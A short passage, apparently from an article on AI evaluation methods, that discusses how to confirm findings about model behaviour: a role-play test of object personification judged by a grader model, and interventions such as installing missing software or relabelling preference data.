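Jiang and colleagues also used new prompts to test a pattern they had found. OpenAI's newer models seemed to treat objects as people more often during role-play, so the researchers generated 185 role-play prompts and had a judge check the answers, which confirmed the trend. This is weaker evidence than the Tulu 3 experiment because it relies on a judge and the prompts were all role-plays. Asking the same questions without the role-play would show how much the behaviour depends on it.

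An intervention has to change the cause that the claim proposes. If missing software seems to explain an agent's failures, evaluators can install it and rerun the tasks, as Transluce did with InterCode. If a preference dataset seems to reward unsafe answers, developers can change those preference labels and retrain the reward model. An analyst who has only transcripts from a model that is no longer available can do neither, and has to rely on held-out texts and human labels.
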